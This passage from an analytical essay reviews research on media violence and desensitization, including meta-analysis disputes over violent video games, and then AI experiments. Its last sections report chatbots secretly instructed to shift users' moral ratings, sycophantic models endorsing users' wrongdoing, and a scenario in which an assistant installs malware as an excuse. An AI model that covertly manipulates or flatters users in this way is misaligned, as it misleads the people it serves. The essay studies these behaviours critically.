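The results are less precise than the title suggests. At the upper end of the confidence interval, an *Apex Legends* player would need to play only 1.6 extra hours a day to become half a point angrier. The sample is a bigger worry, because only 0.18% of the 900,000 *Apex Legends* players the publisher invited agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of the people in the first survey were still answering by the third. People who become furious when they play shooters may be less willing to fill in questionnaires about them. The outcome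 also has little to do with desensitization, since a player who had become numb might report less anger.

### Cultivation research

The survey research that comes closest to addressing norms began before video games. In the late 1960s George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began studying whether television "cultivates" a picture of the world in its viewers. His team asked people, for example, whether their chance of being involved in violence in a given week was closer to one in ten or one in a hundred. Because television shows far more violence than most people encounter, the team expected heavy viewers to choose one in ten more often than light viewers.

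This concerns a slow change in a descriptive norm across a whole population, and has little bearing on whether people approve of violence.

Morgan and Shanahan pooled two decades of cultivation studies in 1997 and found a small average correlation, about 0.09, between television viewing and beliefs, so the two shared less than 1 per cent of their variation. Cultivation researchers reply that comparing heavy and light viewers understates television's influence, because light viewers live among heavy ones and absorb the same ideas. This argument is sound, and it follows the same logic as Rose's example of a population in which everyone smokes, but it can't show that television has a large effect.

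The main objection is that something else may cause both the viewing and the fear. In 1979 Doob and Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto and found that heavy viewers were more afraid of crime but also more likely to live in high-crime areas. The relationship largely disappeared once they accounted for neighbourhood. If local crime correlates with viewing at 0.3 and with fear at 0.3, then viewing and fear will correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 even if television frightens nobody, and 0.09 is the size of the average cultivation effect. Hughes and Hirsch separately reanalysed American survey data that Gerbner's team had used, and found that most of the relationships vanished when they adjusted for several characteristics at once.

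Gerbner's team answered that television affects different groups differently. They argued that it draws people with varied outlooks towards a common view, and that it has more influence where life resembles what is on the screen. Both ideas are plausible, but the team proposed them in response to awkward results. A theory that allows the effect to rise, fall or vanish from group to group is hard to refute unless its supporters predict beforehand how each group will be affected.

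### Communities that gained television late

When television reaches a whole town at once, viewing increases for reasons unrelated to who lives there, so neighbourhood crime is less likely to explain a change in behaviour. This happened in 1973 in a Canadian valley town that had previously had no reception. *The Impact of Television* (1986), by Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues, called the town Notel and compared it with two similar towns, one with a single channel and one with several. Observers watched 45 children from the three towns at play before the signal reached Notel and again two years later. Physical and verbal aggression rose in Notel but did not clearly change in the other towns.

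The comparison towns make this a much better study than a before-and-after survey of Notel alone. But there was only one Notel, so anything else that happened there in those two years could explain the rise. Jonathan Freedman, a psychologist who doubts that media violence causes aggression, pointed out that Notel's children had been no less aggressive than those in the other towns before television came. If television made children aggressive, children in the towns that had already had it for years should have been more aggressive at the start of the study.

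St Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic, gained satellite television in 1995. Tony Charlton and his colleagues filmed young children in school playgrounds before and after it arrived, and found no general increase in antisocial behaviour. They thought one reason might be the island's close community, where adults know the children and watch over them. The study had no comparison island, so something else that improved behaviour at the same time could have hidden a harmful effect of television.

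Neither study can separate the effects of violent programmes from those of television itself, which also keeps children indoors and changes what families do together. The playground observations also did not measure what children or adults thought was acceptable.

### Film releases and assaults

In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) compared the audiences for violent films with daily police reports of assaults, adjusting for season and weather. Between 1995 and 2004, as many as 12 million Americans watched strongly violent films such as *Hannibal* on some weekends, and hardly anyone did on others. The size of the audience depends largely on release dates, not on how violent people feel that week. Something unusual, such as a storm, could still have both filled the cinemas and emptied the streets, so they also repeated the comparison using only the part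 of each audience that they could predict from the following weekend's audience.

For each million people who watched a strongly violent film, there were 1.3% fewer assaults between 6 p.m. and midnight and 1.9% fewer between midnight and 6 a.m. Violent films prevented roughly 1,000 assaults per weekend. There was no sign that the assaults had just been postponed, and no increase over the next three weeks.

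People sitting in a cinema can't start fights in bars, so the fall in assaults doesn't show that screen violence calms people down. If violent people were no more likely than others to see these films, a million viewers would include about one in 300 violent people and keep them off the streets for half the evening, which would cut assaults by about 0.17%. The actual fall was more than seven times larger, so Dahl and DellaVigna infer that violent people are especially keen on violent films. The reduction after the films ended is probably due to less drinking, since American cinemas rarely serve alcohol. The fall was two to three times larger among offenders aged 21 to 24, who can drink legally, than among those aged 17 to 20.

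The study therefore measures the effect of a violent film minus the effect of whatever people would have done instead. Suppose 1,000 young men would get into five fights after a night at a bar, two after a violent film and one after a comedy. A violent film that draws them all out of the bars prevents three fights, even though its violence causes one more fight than the comedy would have. An experimenter who randomly assigned the men to the two films would find only that extra fight.

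Dahl and DellaVigna found indirect evidence that violent films make some viewers more violent. Strongly violent films attract more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should have prevented more assaults after midnight, but they prevented slightly fewer. Any such effect was smaller than the reduction in violence from keeping viewers out of bars for the evening. The inference assumes that potential offenders choose films much as young men in general do, and the researchers estimated young men's choices from ratings on a film website. Their design also can't detect slow normalization, which would affect quiet weekends and blockbuster weekends alike.

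### Repeating these designs with AI

A survey like Przybylski and Weinstein's would be the easiest to repeat with AI outputs. Researchers would need reports of conduct from parents or classmates, and an independent rating of the violence in what each teenager sees. Rating AI outputs is harder than rating games, because a rating board can classify *Grand Theft Auto* once for everybody, but a chatbot writes something different for each user. Participants would have to share their chat histories or viewing records for coders to rate.

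Researchers would need to survey the same people at least three times to separate changes within people from stable differences between them. Each survey would have to ask the same questions about what participants accept and what they think others accept. Starting before children first use AI would largely answer Teng and Bushman's objection to studies that begin after exposure has already started.

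AI companies' logs could be more informative than the ones game publishers shared with Johannes and colleagues. Those logs showed how long people had played but not what they had done in the game. A chatbot's logs contain the text itself, so researchers could measure how much text about torture a user had read last month. Researchers would need users' consent to link the logs to surveys, secure handling of very private conversations, and a response rate far above 0.18%.

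For a natural experiment, researchers would need an event that changed some people's access to AI outputs but not others', along with outcomes for both groups over the same period. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's data-protection authority intervened. Researchers could compare Italy with its neighbours using school bullying records, police data or regular opinion polls. But blocking a chatbot also changes how people spend their evenings, as a film release does. A more useful study would look at a company that tightened its rules on violent stories in one country before another and changed nothing else about the service. If people kept using the chatbot for about as many hours, any difference in outcomes would come mostly from what they read.

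## Why reviews of the same studies disagree

When experiments and surveys give conflicting results, psychologists often pool them, and they have done so many times with many of the same studies. Some concluded that violent games are an established cause of aggression, others that any effect is too small to matter. The averages they found differ much less than their conclusions. They mostly disagree about how far to trust a small average, and nearly all of the debate concerns aggression. Reviewers have paid less attention to desensitization, where the results look somewhat different.

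*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (Anderson and colleagues, 2010) is the review at the centre of the dispute. It combined experiments, one-off surveys and longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. It found significant effects on all six outcomes: aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts, aggressive feelings, bodily arousal, helpfulness, and a joint category of empathy and desensitization. In the experiments, the average correlation between playing a violent game and behaving aggressively was 0.21, or a *d* of about 0.43. Anderson and colleagues saw little sign of publication bias and concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression and for reduced empathy. The psychologist Rowell Huesmann wrote that the review was "nailing the coffin shut" on doubts.

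The joint category is awkward for studying desensitization because it combines questionnaires about how much people usually feel for others with readings of their skin conductance while they watch a film of a beating. A reader can't tell from the average which of the two changed.

### How unpublished failures inflate an average

Suppose violent games have no effect on aggression, and laboratories run 1,000 experiments with 50 people in each group. The true *d* is zero, but chance alone will make the results vary, typically by about √(2/50) = 0.2. To count as significant, a result has to be about 1.96 times that far from zero, so a positive *d* must be above roughly 0.39. About 25 of the 1,000 experiments will get there by luck. If journals publish only those 25, the average in print will be

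0.2 × (0.058 / 0.025) ≈ 0.47

Here 0.058 is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.96, and 0.025 is the share of results beyond that point. Dividing 0.058 by 0.025 gives the average distance of those results from zero.

A *d* of 0.47 is a correlation of about 0.23, slightly more than the average Anderson and colleagues found in experiments. This doesn't mean that their average arose without any real effect. The example requires 39 discarded experiments for each published one, so 100 published experiments would mean nearly 4,000 discarded ones. But researchers who can score the noise-blast task in several ways need fewer attempts to get a positive result, so a milder version of the problem is plausible.

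With 200 people per group instead of 50, the same filter gives a published average of only 0.23, because a larger experiment can reach significance with a smaller effect. One sign of publication bias is therefore that small studies report larger effects than large ones.

### Why the corrections give different answers

In *Overstated evidence for short-term effects of violent games on affect and behavior* (2017), Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder checked the data from the 2010 review for signs of publication bias. They found that effects on aggressive behaviour were smaller in larger experiments, and that suspiciously many p-values fell just under 0.05. They estimated that the true correlation in experiments was at most 0.15 and possibly as low as 0.02. They did not dispute the correlations in surveys.

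Their range is wide because methods of correcting for missing studies make different assumptions about what is missing.

*Trim-and-fill* assumes that without bias the results would scatter evenly around the true effect. It sets aside the results that make the scatter most uneven, finds the centre of the rest, and adds imaginary studies to even out the scatter. For aggressive behaviour, this lowered the average only from 0.21 to 0.18. The method corrects too little when selection is severe. In the example of the 25 lucky experiments, every published *d* is above 0.39, so the centre of any subset is too, and trim-and-fill could never get near the true value of zero.

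*P-curve* estimates an effect from how small the significant p-values are, and leaves out non-significant results. If there is no effect, a fifth of the p-values below 0.05 should also be below 0.01, compared with about three-quarters if there is a real effect that each study had an 80% chance of detecting. The p-values in the best-rated experiments on aggressive behaviour were spread fairly evenly, and p-curve gave an estimate of 0.08.

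Regression methods draw a line through the results and extend it to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part. In the example, experiments with a chance variation of 0.2 have an average effect of 0.47, and those with 0.1 average 0.23, so the line gives an effect of about zero when chance variation is zero, which is correct. But these methods treat any difference between small and large studies as bias. If small laboratories use gorier games or supervise participants more closely, their larger effects may be genuine, in which case the methods correct too much.

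*Selection models* estimate or assume how likely a non-significant result is to be published. If such results have a one-in-four chance of being published, each published one counts as four.

Kepes, Bushman and Anderson, in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern* (2017), thought selective publishing had exaggerated the effect only modestly. When they removed outliers, used trim-and-fill, averaged the five most precise studies and applied a selection model, many of the results stayed fairly close to the original estimate. Hilgard's team replied that trim-and-fill and the five-study average leave much of the bias in place, and that the selection model used publication rates chosen in advance, which might be too generous.

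That criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish that the effect is near zero, because no correction can recover results that nobody reported. The exchange does show that most of the experiments were too small. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a one-sided test for increased aggression, an experiment needs about 140 people if the true correlation is 0.21 and about 960 if it is 0.08. Four out of five of the experiments that the 2010 review rated as best practice had fewer than 140.

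The best-practice label was disputed. Anderson and colleagues reported larger effects in the better experiments, which would be reassuring if the ratings were independent of the results. Hilgard's team found that nearly all the non-significant experiments had been left out of the better group. *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* explains why the rating requires judgement. To qualify, an experiment needed a comparison group that played a game without considerable violence, and people disagree about which games are violent. Some definitions include the Super Mario games. Reviewers may more easily spot a flaw in an experiment if they already know its results were disappointing, even if they don't intend to cheat.

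### Reviews of studies over time

In 2014, *Video games do affect social outcomes* pooled 98 studies with 36,965 participants and supported the majority view that violent games increase aggression. Some reviewers turned to studies of children outside the laboratory. In 2015, Ferguson pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents and found an average correlation of only 0.06 between video games and aggression.

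Part of the difference comes from what they averaged. Ferguson used *partial* correlations, which remove the influence of other characteristics. Suppose violent play and aggression correlate at 0.15 in a school. Being a boy correlates with violent play at 0.4 and with aggression at 0.25. The partial correlation, with sex removed, is

(0.15 − 0.4 × 0.25) / √[(1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.25²)] ≈ 0.06

A reviewer who reports an effect size of 0.15 and one who reports 0.06 could be using data from the same pupils. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), a commentary on Ferguson's review, called his choice of partial correlations unjustified on methodological and theoretical grounds. Controlling for sex is surely right, since playing games doesn't change a pupil's sex. It is harder to say whether reviewers should also control for differences in friendships or family conflict,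 because violent games might have caused some of those differences.

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) tried to meet the critics' objections. According to Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?*, they included only studies that measured overt physical aggression, such as hitting and pushing, and adjusted for things like age and how aggressive the children already were. Across 24 studies, children who played violent games became slightly more aggressive over time, with an average effect of 0.08. Hull called this "not inconsequential", while Ferguson responded that the researchers "don't find much".

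Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth ...*, then pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people, most of them from the studies Prescott's team had used. They preregistered their analysis and said in advance that they would consider any effect below 0.10 too small to be meaningful. The average effect was 0.059 (confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084), which they took as evidence against a meaningful long-term effect.

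That interval includes 0.078, the more exact figure from Prescott's team. Drummond and colleagues emphasise that the variation explained by violent games fell by 43% between the two reviews, but this was a drop from about 0.6% to 0.35%, and chance could account for it. The two teams found nearly the same average but disagreed about how to interpret it.

Drummond and colleagues' more interesting argument is about the quality of the studies. Their tests found no sign of publication bias. They gave each study up to six points for good methods, including a standardized measure of aggression, game ratings by someone other than the player, and preregistration. The ten studies with three points or more had an average effect of 0.012 (−0.010 to 0.034). Studies with a standardized measure averaged 0.026, and the others averaged 0.113. Studies whose introductions cited no conflicting research averaged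 0.114, compared with 0.032 for those that cited some, which may mean that researchers who expect an effect are more likely to find one.

The 2010 review found larger effects in the better studies, while the 2020 review found smaller effects in them. The two reviews covered different kinds of study and defined quality differently. The 2020 criteria are easier to apply consistently, and independent game ratings remove an obvious source of error. But the ten-study result was exploratory, and some of the credited measures, such as the Child Behaviour Checklist, come from clinical use. A checklist for finding seriously troubled children could miss a small increase in ordinary shoving. Only two of the studies were preregistered. Ferguson led both, and neither found an effect.

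Measurement also affects which groups seem vulnerable. Prescott's team found larger effects in white players than in Hispanic or Asian players, and Hull suspected that American culture encourages players to identify with aggressors. Drummond and colleagues point out that most studies of Latino children used the validated checklists, which generally produce smaller effects. In their data, the average effects were 0.073 for white participants, 0.015 for Latinos and 0.027 for Asians, and the differences could have been due to chance.

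### An attempt at common ground

Mathur and VanderWeele (2019) suspected that the disagreement came partly from how reviewers report their results. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* describes how they took three major meta-analyses and estimated what percentage of the true effects exceeded various thresholds, rather than testing whether each average was significant. The true effect can vary between studies because the games and players differ, and an average hides this variation. In all three meta-analyses, most of the effects were above zero, but not far above it. Mathur and VanderWeele saw "considerable consensus" that violent games have consistent but small harmful effects on aggressive behaviour.

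They also corrected the 2010 review for publication bias, using a model that allows effects to vary, and got an average of 0.14. They estimated that practically all the effects were above zero, 76% were above 0.10, and 10% were above 0.20.

In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, Drummond and Sauer objected that Mathur and VanderWeele's method treats strong and weak reviews as equally trustworthy and takes tiny effects at face value. They compared the effects with those in experiments on extrasensory perception, which also have a positive average. Mathur answered that violent games are far more likely to affect aggression than people are to foresee the future, so the same small effect is more believable for games. This is true, but it doesn't address the main worry, which is that if ordinary research practices can produce a small positive average for an effect that doesn't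 exist, they can also add a similar amount to one that does. Mathur and VanderWeele acknowledge that their method doesn't resolve disputes about the quality of the original studies.

| Review | Evidence | Average correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (2010) | Experiments | 0.21 |
| Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) | The same experiments, corrected for bias | 0.02 to 0.15 |
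| Kepes and colleagues (2017) | The same experiments, corrected for bias | No single figure; many estimates not far from 0.21 |
| Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) | 24 longitudinal studies | 0.08 |
| Mathur and VanderWeele (2019) | All studies in the 2010 review, corrected for bias | 0.14 |
| Drummond and colleagues (2020) | 28 longitudinal samples | 0.06 (0.01 in the ten with the best methods) |

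### Desensitization and the psychologists' association

Nothing in the table measures desensitization. The two longitudinal reviews counted only aggressive behaviour, so a child who had stopped caring about other people's pain but never hit anyone would not have affected their results. Hull told Scientific American that children's "sense of right and wrong is being warped", but his team didn't test that claim about norms in their meta-analysis.

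The American Psychological Association (APA) task force on violent media did consider desensitization. It reviewed 170 studies and reported a consistent relation between violent games and more aggression, as well as less "empathy and sensitivity to aggression", in a passage quoted by Reason (2016). The APA's 2015 resolution, quoted in Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression*, called the link with aggressive behaviour "one of the most studied and best established", but did not extend the claim to violent crime.

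Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey (2020), in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, had difficulty reproducing the task force's meta-analysis because it included some studies that didn't seem to contain relevant data and left out many that did. In their own analysis, violent games were negligibly related to aggressive and helpful behaviour, weakly related to aggressive thoughts and feelings, and more strongly related to desensitization. They judged that weak research practices and researchers' expectations had inflated the effects, especially in experiments.

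This is notable because Ferguson is among the field's best-known sceptics, and even his team found that the link with desensitization stood out. The finding should still carry limited weight, because "stronger" here means stronger than negligible, and the team's warning about inflated effects applies especially to experiments. Many of the desensitization experiments tested people minutes after they played, and the two-week trial that waited a day before testing found no numbing in people's ratings.

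Games could be linked with numbness but hardly at all with aggression, even if numbness makes people more aggressive, because empathy and aggression are only weakly correlated. Lacko and colleagues cite meta-analyses that put the correlation at about −0.10. If violent games lowered empathy with a correlation of −0.2, the expected effect on aggression by that route would be (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.02, which any of these reviewers would have trouble distinguishing from zero. The studies of aggression therefore can't rule out desensitization, though desensitization of that size would give little reason to expect more violence.

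The association's position has become more cautious. In 2017 its division for media psychology urged politicians and journalists to stop linking violent games to serious real-world aggression. When the association revised its resolution in 2020, it kept the claim of a small, reliable association with aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but warned that there was not enough evidence of a causal link to violent behaviour and that blaming violence on games was "not scientifically sound". The revision was prompted by people who had treated evidence about noise blasts as evidence about mass shootings. It was mainly a change of emphasis, because the 2015 document had already separated aggression from crime.

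### Retractions and numbers nobody could check

A meta-analysis also depends on the original data being real and correctly reported. *"Boom, Headshot!"* (Whitaker and Bushman, 2012) reported that people who had played a violent shooting game fired a replica pistol at a mannequin more accurately and hit its head more often. Two other psychologists, Markey and Elson, noticed irregularities in the data. Ohio State University couldn't confirm the questionable values because the original records were unavailable, and the journal *Communication Research* retracted the paper in 2017. The study measured marksmanship, so its retraction makes little difference to the evidence about aggression or numbness.

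Hilgard later reported implausible statistics in several studies of violent media and aggression by a psychologist at Southwest University in China. Journals retracted two of the papers, one on violent games and one on pictures of weapons. The university blamed poor statistical knowledge and did not find sufficient evidence of fraud.

Errors like these can enter a review because reviewers usually copy effect sizes from published papers and never see the data. If ten sound studies have an average correlation of 0.05 and one faulty study has a correlation of 0.40, counting all eleven equally raises the average to 0.08, and readers can't tell that the increase comes from an error. Retracting the faulty paper later doesn't change an average that has already been published and cited.

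Reviews can also disagree about studies that were conducted honestly. Drummond and colleagues found that some effect sizes in the review by Prescott's team appeared higher than those in the original papers. In other cases, the original researchers supplied different figures when asked. The data for one study had been lost, so nobody could check its effect size. Drummond and colleagues acknowledge that Prescott's team may have obtained special analyses from the researchers. Sharing the data and calculations behind each effect size would settle such questions quickly.

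### When is a small effect too small?

If the average is about 0.05, someone still has to decide whether it matters. Drummond and colleagues chose 0.10 as their *smallest effect of interest*, the size below which they would treat an effect as too small to act on. One of the paper's reviewers wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. The threshold serves two purposes that are easy to confuse. It screens out effects that may be too small to justify a policy, and it screens out correlations that may not reflect any real effect. In large samples, nearly everything correlates slightly with everything else, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "crud factor", and flawed questionnaires can produce a correlation of 0.05 even when games have no effect.

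Hull thinks such effects are larger than they look. In one of his earlier studies, with an effect of 0.083, 4.8% of children who rarely played violent games were sent to the principal's office for fighting within eight months, compared with 9% of frequent players. For two groups of equal size, those rates do correspond to a correlation of almost exactly 0.083. The rate among frequent players is nearly double, but the difference is only about 4 children in 100. The comparison doesn't show that the games caused the extra fights.

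The best argument for taking small, diffuse harms seriously is that they can affect many people when exposure is very common. Mathur makes this general point. Suppose aggression follows a bell curve, and people more than two standard deviations above average cause serious trouble. They make up 2.28% of the population. If a popular kind of game or video moves everyone up by 0.05 standard deviations, the share above the same cutoff becomes 2.56%. Among a million people, that is about 2,800 more above the cutoff, even though the change in any one person would be too small to notice.

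The calculation assumes that the effect is real. The confidence interval for the ten better studies in the 2020 review ran from −0.010 to 0.034. Treated as a difference between two groups of equal size, that range runs from about 1,100 fewer people over the line per million to about 3,900 more. Multiplying by a large population increases the possible harm and the uncertainty in the same proportion.

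It also assumes that the effect lasts. If the effect wore off an hour after a daily session, about one player in 24 would be affected at any moment, and the 2,800 would shrink to around 120. Some defenders instead expect small effects to build up with each exposure. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies with longer gaps between surveys. They overstate this result when they say it directly contradicts accumulation, because elsewhere they describe the same trend as showing that the gap has little impact, and a longer gap between surveys isn't the same as more hours of play. Still, nobody has shown that the effects accumulate.

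Finally, the calculation moves everyone by the same amount. If a tenth of people instead moved by 0.5 standard deviations and the rest didn't move, the average would still be 0.05, but now about 4,400 more people per million would cross the line. If only unusually gentle people changed, hardly anybody would cross it. So an average correlation isn't enough to calculate how many people are harmed.

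Lacko and colleagues complain that the general aggression model doesn't give a threshold for how large an effect has to be to matter, or specify how effects should grow with age and exposure. They accuse Teng and Bushman of calling results that contradict the model small, even when those results were larger than supportive results that Teng and Bushman considered meaningful. A threshold chosen before anyone sees the data would at least apply to both kinds of result.

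## What experiments with AI systems have found

Experiments have tested whether chatbots can change people's moral judgments, and whether interacting with an AI changes how people treat one another afterwards. Most found effects within minutes, some for the worse and some for the better. But none exposed people to anything like the violent vegetable clips or a torture role-play. The closest they came to cruelty was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, and dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several.

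### Why game results may not transfer

*Grand Theft Auto* rewards players for killing, but they can't ask the game whether killing is right, as they could with a chatbot. If a user tortures a prisoner in a role-play and then asks whether he went too far, the chatbot may reply that the prisoner deserved it, or that torture is always wrong. The first reply should normalize cruelty more than a game that can't answer, and the second should normalize it less. Chatbots from two companies could therefore affect the same user in opposite ways.

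A chatbot can also write harsher material whenever its user gets bored. This would increase exposure for the few people who most want such material, while most users never ask for a torture scene. The average effect could then be smaller than that of games, even if the effect on those few were larger.

Gu and colleagues point out that habits carry over more easily between settings that people see as similar. Typing to a chatbot is much more like talking to a person than pressing a button in a game is like hitting one, so chatbot habits should spill over more into how people speak to and judge one another. The same reasoning gives no grounds to expect a weaker reaction to blood, because a written torture scene looks less like a real injury than a modern game does.

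The effect of letting users write the cruelty themselves is less clear. According to self-perception theory, which Gu and colleagues cite, people infer their own attitudes partly from what they have done. A user who has written ten torture scenes may conclude that he doesn't much mind torture. But game players also choose to shoot, and the men in Lengersdorff's two-week trial killed thousands of characters and showed no clear desensitization. A writer also decides what happens next and knows he invented the victim, which may help him keep the story separate from life.

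Other differences point to smaller effects. Users know that a chatbot has no feelings to hurt, and *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* argues that it is unclear whether people who are rude to AI assistants go on to be rude to people. Users may also blame the chatbot for what it says. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked people to read about an assistant that downloaded malicious software at work to create an excuse for falling behind. Readers thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was human. A chatbot that praised torture might similarly lower people's opinion of chatbots without changing their opinion of torture, though Manoli and colleagues did not test this.

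### No direct test of desensitization

There appears to be no published experiment that measured whether people react less to suffering after seeing violent AI output. The closest evidence on whether people come to feel less is still the trials with games and films.

In *How Human is AI?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to respond to ChatGPT's first answer with anger, blame or praise, or to stay neutral. They gave each group a definition and an example of the emotion it had to express. A study of cruelty that users write themselves could use the same method, assigning some people to write a torture scene and others to write an equally tense scene without torture. But snapping at a chatbot over a poor answer is very different from torturing a character, so the original experiment provides little evidence about desensitization.

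### Persuading people that an act is less immoral

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI can change what people find acceptable. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong (average age 23) rated how immoral eight mildly immoral acts were, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and how much punishment the person who did each one deserved. In one example, a judge takes a case in which the defendant is his friend. In another, a man loudly tells his wife that her cooking is awful.

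After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, it emphasised excuses such as pressure or good motives. If the rating was below 5, it emphasised factors such as foreseeable harm. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again immediately after the conversation, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

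The average rating of acts that the chatbot tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people in the analysis who had also rated some acts below 5, the average rating of acts that it tried to condemn rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Average ratings in the control rounds hardly changed.

*Regression to the mean* could produce the same pattern without any persuasion. Suppose a woman usually rates an act 6, but she is in a bad mood and rates it 8. Her next rating will probably be lower even if no one tries to persuade her. The chatbot's instructions were to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and ratings would tend to move in those directions anyway.

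The main comparison doesn't correct for regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues calculated a persuasion index, the change in each rating as a proportion of the original rating. In the persuasion rounds, a fall from 8 to 6 and a rise from 3 to 5 both counted as positive. In the control rounds, rises counted as positive and falls as negative, so regression from the two ends of the scale would tend to cancel out. The persuasive chatbot could therefore score higher on the index even if it persuaded nobody.

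In a supplement, Teng and colleagues say they have ruled out this explanation. They split the control acts into those participants initially rated above 5 and those rated below 5, and compared each set with the matching persuasion rounds. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly more in the persuasion rounds, toward both leniency (*p* = 0.045) and strictness (*p* = 0.008). This is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

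The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, scores for the highly rated control acts fell significantly, while scores for the acts that the chatbot had excused did not. Teng and colleagues interpret this as persuasion lasting and regression happening only in the controls. But it also means that the difference between the two sets was shrinking. Participants probably remembered their first answers five minutes later, so little regression may have appeared until the follow-up. Teng and colleagues don't compare the change from the first rating to the third in the two sets, which would show how much of the effect remained.

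The paper's effect sizes are also wrong. When the same people are in both conditions, *d* is the *t* value (the average difference divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the number of people. For the immediate comparison of persuasion indexes, *t* was 3.514 with 51 people, so

*d* = 3.514 / √51 ≈ 0.49

Teng and colleagues report 0.181 for the first measurement and 0.413 for the follow-up two weeks later, but their *t* value for the follow-up implies 0.31. The reported figures more than double over the two weeks, while those implied by the *t* values fall.

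Most of the paper's other values of *d* appear to be the standard deviation of the change, rather than the change divided by that standard deviation. For the acts that the chatbot condemned, the rating had risen by 1.48 points at the follow-up, and the reported *d* is 2.269. If 2.269 is the standard deviation, *t* is 1.48 / (2.269 / √26) ≈ 3.3, which matches the reported *p* of 0.008 after correcting for three comparisons. If it were *d*, *t* would be 11.6 and *p* would be far smaller.

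Recalculated this way, the change towards strictness was about 0.79 immediately and 0.65 two weeks later, and the change towards leniency was 0.61 and 0.64. These effects are substantial, though the later figures may include some regression. But the recalculated figures don't support the paper's claim that the effect "even" strengthened. Average ratings moved slightly further, by an amount that could be due to chance, while participants' changes became more varied.

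The chatbot had little lasting effect on how much punishment participants wanted. The persuasion index for punishment was higher than in the control rounds immediately after the conversations (*p* = 0.026) but not two weeks later (*p* = 0.62). When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants did not want significantly less punishment at either point. When it argued for strictness, they wanted more punishment only at the follow-up. So a person may come to see hitting a pupil as less immoral and still want the teacher punished about as much. Teng and colleagues suggest that punishment didn't change because they had told the chatbot to target judgments of immorality.

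The control chatbot talked about cats and dogs, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the persuasive chatbot's arguments and how much from thinking about the act for five minutes. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation because they rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to change moral judgments, and most violent stories are written without such instructions.

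### Conforming to a machine

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether people adopt an AI's moral answers when it isn't arguing with them. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups, all of which answered 18 trolley-problem dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone, and another answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. The other two groups heard answers from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice played by an assistant. For one of these two groups, the answers came with a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

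Venerina and colleagues report that people conformed much more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that didn't (*d* = 0.80), and about as much as they did to the actors. The comparison with the actors is imprecise because each group had about 41 people. The difference of 0.22 in favour of the actors has a confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.65, so the actors could have been considerably more influential.

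The paper is also unclear about what counts as conforming. In one passage, conformity means agreeing with answers most people would reject. In another, it means giving answers close to "predicted" ones, which were taken from the group that answered alone. But someone whose answers were close to that group's would seem to have resisted conforming. The paper also says that the scripted answers followed moral rules instead of maximising the number of lives saved, yet one of its examples of the AI's reasoning favours saving more lives. The results suggest that giving reasons made a difference, but the direction of the effect is unclear.

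A simpler finding, the gap between people's public and private answers, is more useful for studying norms. Participants answered aloud and also in writing on a private form. On the call with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3% in both AI groups. People apparently went along with the actors in public while disagreeing in private, and felt no such pressure from the AI. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI that gave reasons had changed people's minds. But people who ignored the AI would also have given matching answers, as nearly everyone did when it gave no reasons.

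### When the AI takes the user's side

Chatbots can excuse bad behaviour without secret instructions to do so, because many are *sycophantic*, meaning that they agree with or flatter users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current rates may differ.

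Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. In an earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

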